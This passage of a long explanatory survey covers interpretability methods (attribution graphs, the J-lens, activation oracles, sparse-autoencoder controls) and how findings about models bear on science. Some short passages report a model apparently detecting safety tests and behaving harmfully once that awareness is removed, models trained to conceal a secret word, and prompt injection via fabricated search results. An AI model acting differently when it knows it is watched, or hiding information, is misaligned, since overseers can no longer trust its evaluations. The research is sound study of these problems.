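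6. Change these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose the score for "Austin" is 6, with 3 from the Texas features, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 directly from the Dallas features. The graph then predicts that removing the Texas features would lower the score to 3. Removing the Dallas features would lower it to 2, because the Texas features depend on them.

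The real graph had a similar structure. The Dallas features activated the Texas features, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and both routes led to "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model combines two-step recall with a shortcut.

In the sixth step, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

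This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### A planned rhyme and a borrowed sum

Another graph showed how the model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

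A model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. How often it does so is unclear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may have improvised.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5, which is addition modulo 10. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which poorly described its own computation.

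The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A researcher who studied only sums would have missed this use of the feature.

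Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. When the model produces the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

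### Words held ready

The transcoder's features need labels, and training it is expensive. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a cheaper method that describes activations with words from the model's own vocabulary. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, they measured how a small change in its activations affects the activations of the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

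J = average of (change in the final layer / small change in this layer)

The researchers calculate J, a table of numbers, once per layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and the result by the model's output weights, gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A high score means that activations like these tend to make the model output that token at some point, though not necessarily next. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output weights directly to the layer's activations. It works well in the last few layers but less well in earlier ones.

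The highest-scoring words were often in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, when a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model answered "8".

The J-lens also assigns each word a direction in activation space, so the researchers could swap one concept for another. If an activation vector contains 3 times the spider direction and 0.5 times the ant direction, the swap changes these to 0.5 times spider and 3 times ant and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. After such a swap, the model answered "6".

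They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the answer matching the new fact in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method failed more often when the same concept was needed to answer several different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 of these trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that do not match any single token.

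Swapping France for China might change the answer simply because the direction for "France" partly contains the direction for "Paris", so that the swap also exchanges the capitals. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate fact with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the fact before it has computed the answer.

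### Readable in every task, used in some

Another experiment separated what researchers can read from what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but not named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" scored highly whatever the task was. They then swapped the Spanish and French directions:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
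|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model must also represent the language in some other way, since it continued in Spanish after the swap. The J-lens finds a version that the model uses to answer questions. A probe for the language could have scored perfectly on all five tasks without distinguishing that version from the other. As with the neutrino model, whether a model uses a feature depends on which output is examined.

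The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of the activations made up of a few J-lens directions. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, they computed a vector for each intermediate fact by averaging activations over prompts that implied the fact, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainders did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

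They also deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Under the heaviest version of this deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Deletion hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, but it made summaries and translations worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

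One use of the J-lens comes closer to scientific discovery. When Sonnet 4.5 received a protein's raw amino acid sequence, the J-lens gave words for the protein's biological function, which was already known. A swap like the one used for spiders and ants could test whether the model relies on this information to answer questions about the protein.

### Does this amount to a workspace?

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of these processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

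Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neural version of the theory. They and their colleagues also note that the model differs from the brain in largely lacking activity that sustains itself by circulating between regions. Another difference is that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once, whereas people can hold three or four items in mind. A later analysis suggested that the 25 directions represent only about six ideas. In a second commentary in the collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long call the case for a workspace "not conclusive".

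Erik Hoel is harsher. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. According to a summary in axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he objects that the study keeps few of the theory's requirements beyond those that naturally come with the ability to report something. He also points out that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the logit lens is less reliable, particularly in earlier layers.

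Part of Hoel's objection seems right. The J-lens selects directions because they make the model say certain words, so swapping them predictably changes what the model reports. But the method does not guarantee that exchanging "spider" for "ant" will change the model's answer from 8 to 6. That result is evidence about how the model answers questions, whether or not the word "workspace" is justified.

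Neel Nanda, who was first author on the modular addition study, now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In the third commentary, he accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens partly reveals it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there, so he would use it to generate hypotheses and then test them with other methods.

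### Asking a second model

A list of words does not show how its concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or several. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe another model's activations in full sentences. Their activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, where the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own. They then ask the oracle a question in ordinary language.

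Anthropic describes three kinds of training examples in its summary of the work:

- The model under study has received an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle learns to answer questions about how the model will behave.
- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about the text that produced the activations, for example whether it is positive.
- The oracle predicts the text that came before or after a token from that token's activations. Nobody has to label these examples, so researchers can produce them in large numbers.

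The researchers tested the oracle on models that had been altered to conceal information. In one test, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They extracted its activations at the start of its reply and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle matched or beat the best earlier method in three of four tests of this general kind. In the fourth, careful questioning of the model itself worked better. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, before the researchers altered that model, so its success suggests that the original and altered models represent much of their information in the same way.

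### When the reader invents the answer

An oracle is also a capable language model, so it may infer something that the model under study did not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the model's. In the worst case, it might make a plausible guess. A linear probe carries less of this risk because it can do little by itself.

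The third kind of training, in which an oracle learns to reconstruct text from activations, creates a similar problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such an oracle can reconstruct the prompt and then base its answer on the reconstructed text. The answer may be correct but reveal nothing about how the other model interpreted the prompt. Researchers could check for this by giving a copy of the oracle the text without the activations. If the copy does as well, the activations did not improve the oracle's answers.

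Early tests give reasons for caution. Karvonen and colleagues had a model write a detailed description of the film *Her*, and three of the description's 14 details were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as uncertain, two of which were errors. Asking the original model follow-up questions worked about as well. This was a single informal example that the researchers did not pursue. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracle's free-text answers were too general to check, and notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

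Some of these faults may be reducible. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers at once. Another approach is to ask the same question many times and keep only the answers that agree. This should remove random errors, but an oracle with a strong prior could give the same wrong answer every time.

Invented answers would be especially hard to detect in scientific discovery, because an oracle's explanation might come from textbooks in its training data. An oracle's answer needs a separate test, as do the automatic labels for protein features.

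### From small open models to frontier models

Most researchers outside the large AI companies can examine only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of these are smaller than the most capable commercial models. If findings about them also hold for the largest models, far more people can contribute to understanding those models.

The methods have worked fairly well across models. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion to the *Biology* study, developed attribution graphs on an 18-layer language model before the team concentrated on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for popular open-weight models. Activation oracles improved with more varied training data in all four models compared (three open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

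Particular findings have carried over less reliably. Nanda's group received an early draft of the J-lens study and repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. Their results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model was about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
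| Intermediate steps in multilingual questions | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The fourth result could still have a simpler explanation, that the directions for a country and its capital overlap, which the Claude experiments seemed to rule out. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two real steps. He says the two failures may come from mistakes by his team or from using a less capable model. He accepts the study's main claims but doubts that all the details about the J-space hold for other models.

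Within the Claude family, too, larger models were generally better at keeping a concept in mind when instructed to. In the earlier study, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. A large model may therefore have mechanisms that a small one lacks. It may also have replaced a simple mechanism found in the small model with a better one. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none.

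The J-lens can make two models seem to represent different concepts when only their vocabularies differ, because it can't show a concept unless the model has a single token for it. Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" scored highly when a sentence was ambiguous. The group suspects that English-language models have a similar concept but that the lens cannot show it.

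Further training can change what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Both versions had a J-space, but only the trained assistant's contained words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety while the model was still reading the user's message. Studying an open model before this training could reveal how it recalls facts but miss how the finished assistant responds to people.

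### From fixed prompts to long tasks

An AI agent works by running a language model repeatedly. It may search the web, read the results, write code and correct its mistakes over thousands of tokens. Because each step is an ordinary run of the model on text, researchers can save the full record of a task, feed it to the frozen model later and examine the activations at any step without connecting any tools.

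The J-lens can reveal things that an agent did not write down. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection", although the model's output did not necessarily express them. "Injection" refers to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Nanda was impressed because the idea would not have occurred to him on first reading. The lens needs only one multiplication per layer, so researchers could apply it to many agent records and select the suspicious ones for closer study.

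Researchers can replay a record only if somebody has first let the agent do the task, in the real world or a simulation. A set of short prompts contains only the situations that the researchers thought of, so it may never include a behaviour that depends on a failed search, an unexpected file or a mistake made an hour earlier. The two-step questions and rhymes described above test individual computations and cannot show how often such a behaviour occurs.

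Even with a complete record, the methods explain only small pieces. An attribution graph covers a single output token, and it was informative for about a quarter of prompts. If the outcome of a task depended on ten decisions, and researchers had an independent one-in-four chance of explaining each, they would explain all ten in about one in a million tasks. The chances are not actually independent, and people may need to understand only one crucial decision, but finding it among thousands of tokens is also difficult.

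An agent also keeps much of its intermediate work in text. In the mathematics results, writing out the steps made the model less dependent on its J-space. The activations at one token may therefore show little sign of a plan that the model wrote down earlier and will reread when needed. In that case, researchers also need to examine the written reasoning, even though the addition example shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong.

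Testing a model can change its behaviour. In some safety evaluations, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but hard to measure this way, because removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, which can change the rest of its answer. If the effect is real, good behaviour on an artificial prompt is weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

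Finding no sign of harm inside a model would not prove that it is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become as automatic as continuing a Spanish text and bypass the J-space. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model's attribution graphs should only modestly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous, because their method could easily have missed one.

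## How to tell whether a finding is really in the model

Some of these studies establish far more about the model than others. Hu and colleagues offer a way to compare them, drawn partly from neuroscience, where researchers have long faced similar problems. Their six principles amount to six questions:

1. How much does the result depend on the way researchers measured it?
2. Is the chosen object of study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, the right one?
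3. Does the network use the information that researchers can read from it?
4. If a component matters, what does it do?
5. How do the components work together?
6. What stays the same in other training runs or under other conditions?

A study may address only some of these questions, and a later answer can give reason to revisit an earlier one. For example, a circuit that changes with every training run may have been the wrong object to study.

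### Dependence on the measurement

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and by chance some seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks, where a method produces an explanation even though the network contains no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest of these errors, but it does not rule out a result that is far better than guessing and still no better than the same analysis would produce on an untrained network.

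Probes can succeed even on meaningless labels. A probe that receives n activations can generally fit any labels for n + 1 examples, so with AlphaZero's 16,384 activations it could fit coin-toss labels for 16,385 positions. Testing the probe on new examples usually exposes this, but not always. If every word has a fixed random label, so that "bread" is always 1 and "Tuesday" is always 0, a probe can memorise the labels and succeed on new sentences that contain the same words. Researchers call this a control task, and a probe for a real concept should clearly outperform a probe for a control task. McGrath and colleagues ran a related check on AlphaZero by training probes to predict random numbers.

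Another control keeps the labels and removes the training. Researchers repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that judge from the layers of BERT, a language model, whether sentences from film reviews are positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they never did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random copies only in the middle layers. Many words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can often be right just by recognising the word, and random layers preserve enough information to do this.

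In a third experiment, probes estimated the location of places from their names. They reached an r² of about 0.45 using only the embeddings of a small language model, before any layer had processed them. In copies of the model that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers. This comparison measures what the layers add, not whether the model learned any geography, because both versions use the trained embeddings.

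### Features from untrained networks

Methods that need no labels have the same problem. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's answer, but they can look plausible even after researchers randomise the network's weights. A saliency map that matches a doctor's expectations is therefore weak evidence unless a randomised network produces a different one.

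Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested SAEs this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

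In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise at every word, so the test can detect some failures. In the smallest models, copies with random weights scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The descriptions of random features may well be accurate. Most words are rare, so text has the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find, and random layers may preserve it. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

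The protein study by Simon and Zou did better on this control, since no feature matched a biological concept after they shuffled the model's weights. A match with an expert database is harder to get by accident than a good score for an automatic description. But most of their features had no database match, and the automatic descriptions of those features also need a comparison with random weights.

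### The right object of study

Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised in whatever units their method returns. Neuroscientists learned to be careful about this because they could still read details of an animal's task from its prefrontal cortex activity after leaving out all the neurons that individually responded to those details. As a control, researchers can check whether a finding still holds one level of organisation up or down.

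The choice of component size can change what a researcher concludes about a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, were much the same across examples of one task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example. Describing either kind as "the circuit for this task" could therefore be wrong, the first because it isn't specific to the task and the second because it doesn't hold across examples.

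SAE features may not be the right units either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common directions. If real models are similar, SAEs are most likely to miss the rare features that might interest a scientist most.

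They also trained SAEs on real language models while fixing one part at random values or keeping it close to them. These partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
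| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines is only partly random, because it let each dictionary vector move away from its starting direction until the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A vector that has moved this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Still, the differences in the table are small enough that high scores on these tests can't establish that an SAE's features are really in the model.

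### Sparse autoencoders or probes

Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect can train a probe on labelled examples instead of searching an SAE for a matching feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with simpler probes on a range of classification tasks, and was one of several studies that year in which SAEs did worse than simple methods on practical tasks. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations also did slightly better than the single SAE feature in the prophage tests.

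*Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective for known concepts but argues that they are powerful tools for finding unknown ones. In the Alzheimer's study, for example, the SAE drew the team's attention to fragment length, which they had not expected to matter most.

The defence is reasonable, but errors are hardest to notice when researchers are searching for unknown concepts. Without labels, they cannot calculate how accurately a feature detects a concept. They may have only an automatic description of the feature, and such descriptions can score well even for features from untrained networks. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, though, researchers can label examples of it and train a probe as a check.

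### Readable and used

A network may contain information that plays no part in its answer. Similarly, researchers can read an object's category from activity in much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can remove or change it and see whether the output changes as expected.

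The best work on language models tests a finding by changing a concept inside the model and checking whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, and Claude then gave the number of legs an ant has. In chess, McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero, but they did not change those concepts to see whether AlphaZero would choose other moves.

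An intervention needs its own control, because almost any damage to a network changes its output a little. In the neutrino model, removing the feature for bright events changed the predicted direction barely more than removing unrelated features did. Without that comparison, researchers might have mistaken the change for a small but real effect.

### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention's effect may mislead researchers about what a component does. Suddenly silencing a certain area of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same area, the bird's song soon recovers. Sudden silencing exaggerates the area's role in singing because it also disturbs the areas that receive signals from the silenced one.

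The opposite error is common in neural networks. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies with the input. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head normally adds 1 but adds 3 when the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the score by only 1, so that head looks a third as important as it is. Researchers can avoid this error by holding the later head at its normal value, which makes the score fall by the full 3.

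Duplicate parts can hide an effect completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two neurons, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either of them is 1:

| Intervention | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

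Someone who removed the two neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both, or switching one on when the input is 0, shows that they do. Similarly, removing Geneformer's 50 best attention heads had little effect, but this doesn't show that those heads are unimportant, because the other 274 may contain the same information.

An intervention can also change the output as predicted without showing how the network usually works. For example, inserting a vector may activate a route through the network that is normally dormant. Researchers therefore need to predict not only the final answer but also which later quantities will change and which will stay the same if a component has the role they think it has. Swapping Spanish for French in Claude, for instance, changed some later quantities and left others the same.

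### How the parts work together

Knowing what each part of a system does is not enough to know how the parts depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, neurons on both sides of its brain prepare for it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can apparently maintain the preparation and restore the other, which neither experiment alone would have revealed.

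Several incompatible accounts of a network may pass the usual test, which is whether a circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour by itself. In the example with neurons A and B, A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. A and B are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Switching each neuron on in turn singles out the circuit with both neurons, because only that circuit predicts all the results.

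In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a small network trained on XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in a circuit, they then looked for simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

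They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement them. A match counted only if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. This test is stricter, but 159 matches passed it, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

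The problem is probably less severe for realistic tasks than for XOR, which has only four possible inputs and so gives an explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell. But the problem does not disappear with more varied data, since they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

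*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes cases in which circuit-finding methods return structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. Researchers then need to describe the computation and treat each list of components as one version of it. Researchers studying modular addition went through this process when they compared the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

### What stays the same across runs

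An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs for a small language model shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs for the larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30%.

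When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate automatic descriptions, so anyone who trains a single SAE is likely to miss features they would have found interpretable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75%, much higher than the shares in the earlier study, but these SAEs had only 16,384 features each, and the researchers compared only the decoder vectors.

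The unstable features were not simply noise. Different SAEs can describe the same region of activation space with different features. Imagine that two SAEs have learned these dictionary vectors for one region:

| First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

No vector in the first SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the second, so none count as shared. Yet both sets of three vectors span the same three-dimensional subspace of a larger layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also described the unstable features of the other SAEs well. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 directions were unrelated and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 unrelated directions reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in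 the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the recurring subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Two subspaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance, so a recurring subspace is much weaker evidence for a particular concept than a recurring feature is.

Repeating the training is a useful control because it can expose problems that automatic descriptions miss. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had good descriptions. The stable features also mattered more to the trained model. Removing them harmed its predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a comparison that adjusted for unstable features being active less often.

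But stability does not guarantee that a feature is real. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the standard setting, about 8% of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion words or parts of words.

Few of the scientific studies report this control. The neutrino study does, and the control cast doubt on its noise feature. The network can also vary. The four AlphaZero networks differed on the Berlin Defence, and training more SAEs on just one of them would not have revealed this.

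### Controls in the main cases

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence about a model to the weakest. Modular addition comes first because researchers could test their explanation on every possible input.

| Case | Main controls | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Removed key frequencies and others; replaced neurons with formulas; trained other networks | How the neurons multiply, which Yip and colleagues later explained for the Pizza |
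| Neutrinos (Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues) | Matched events; removed comparable features; trained three more SAEs | Properties with no single feature, such as an event's shape |
| Language models (Gurnee and colleagues) | Swapped concepts; compared this with swapping the answer; had another group repeat some tests | Concepts without a single token |
| Language models (Lindsey and colleagues) | Changed features in the original model | Why the model attends where it does |
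| Proteins (Simon and Zou) | Shuffled the weights; used separate proteins; compared steering with other features | Whether the model uses features beyond the collagen example |
| Human concepts in chess (McGrath and colleagues) | Probed the raw input and a random network; predicted random numbers; repeated the training | Interventions on the concepts |
| Orbits (Vafa and colleagues) | Compared the model with an oracle that received the true state | Reading the frozen model, which Internò and colleagues later did |
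| Single cells (Kendiukhov) | Compared attention with simple statistics; removed random heads; trained a second SAE on other cells | A case where regulation is known to be present |
| New chess concepts (Schut and colleagues) | Taught student networks with random positions as a comparison | A control group for the grandmasters |
| CT scans (Holland and colleagues) | Tested feature names on new patients and at other hospitals | Interventions inside the models |
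| DNA (Goodfire) | Compared features with annotations; scrambled the viral fragments | Whether Evo 2 uses the prophage feature |
| Retinas (Poplin and colleagues) | Had doctors judge heatmaps without knowing the prediction | Heatmaps from the networks that made the accurate predictions |

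## When a finding about a model supports a claim about the world

An explanation can pass all of these controls and still be wrong about the protein, patient or planet that the model makes predictions about. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that more accurate models and better explanations cannot solve this problem by themselves.

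### Two checks and what they leave out

Oh and Jin call the phenomenon f, the model that predicts it h, and the explanation of the model g. Reliability compares the predictions of h with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness compares g with h. A researcher who claims that one gene switches on another also needs evidence that h works the way f does. Even perfect scores on both checks would not provide this evidence, because neither check uses any information about the causes or mechanisms behind f.

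For example, suppose that a colony starts with one cell and every cell divides once an hour. Two models receive the number of hours and predict the number of cells:

- Model A puts the number of hours, t, into the formula 2ᵗ.
- Model B starts with 1 and doubles it once for every hour.

Models A and B both predict that a colony will have 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 cells, and both are always right. A researcher who studies model A reports that it calculates the count from the time since the start, while a researcher who studies model B reports that it doubles the previous count. Both explanations describe their models accurately, but only the second also describes how the colony grows.

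An experiment can distinguish the two explanations. If someone removes four of the eight cells after three hours, the first explanation, read as a claim about the colony, predicts 16 cells an hour later. The second correctly predicts 8. Without the experiment, the researcher with model B would have a true belief, but no better evidence for it than the researcher with model A had for a false one. Oh and Jin conclude that such a belief is true by luck and does not count as knowledge.

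DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some regions with no sign of disease, including the edges of the image and the markers that show which side is left or right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch, so the network did rely on the markers, as the maps indicated. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the network had learned to tell the sources apart. Its performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

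As with the CT scanners, testing a network at new hospitals cannot reveal a confounder that all the hospitals share. For instance, the way patients were positioned for an X-ray was related to the diagnosis in both of the study's data sets. If this were true at every hospital, and no sick patient were ever positioned like a healthy one, a network that used position would always agree with one that used the lungs, no matter how many hospitals tested them. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to edit an image to create such a patient, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either would require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that they cannot get from the network.

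### How it might work and how it does work

Oh and Jin distinguish a strong reading of an explanation of a model, as an account of how the phenomenon actually works, from a weak reading, as an account of how it might work. They take the distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which illustrates it with a model from the social sciences.

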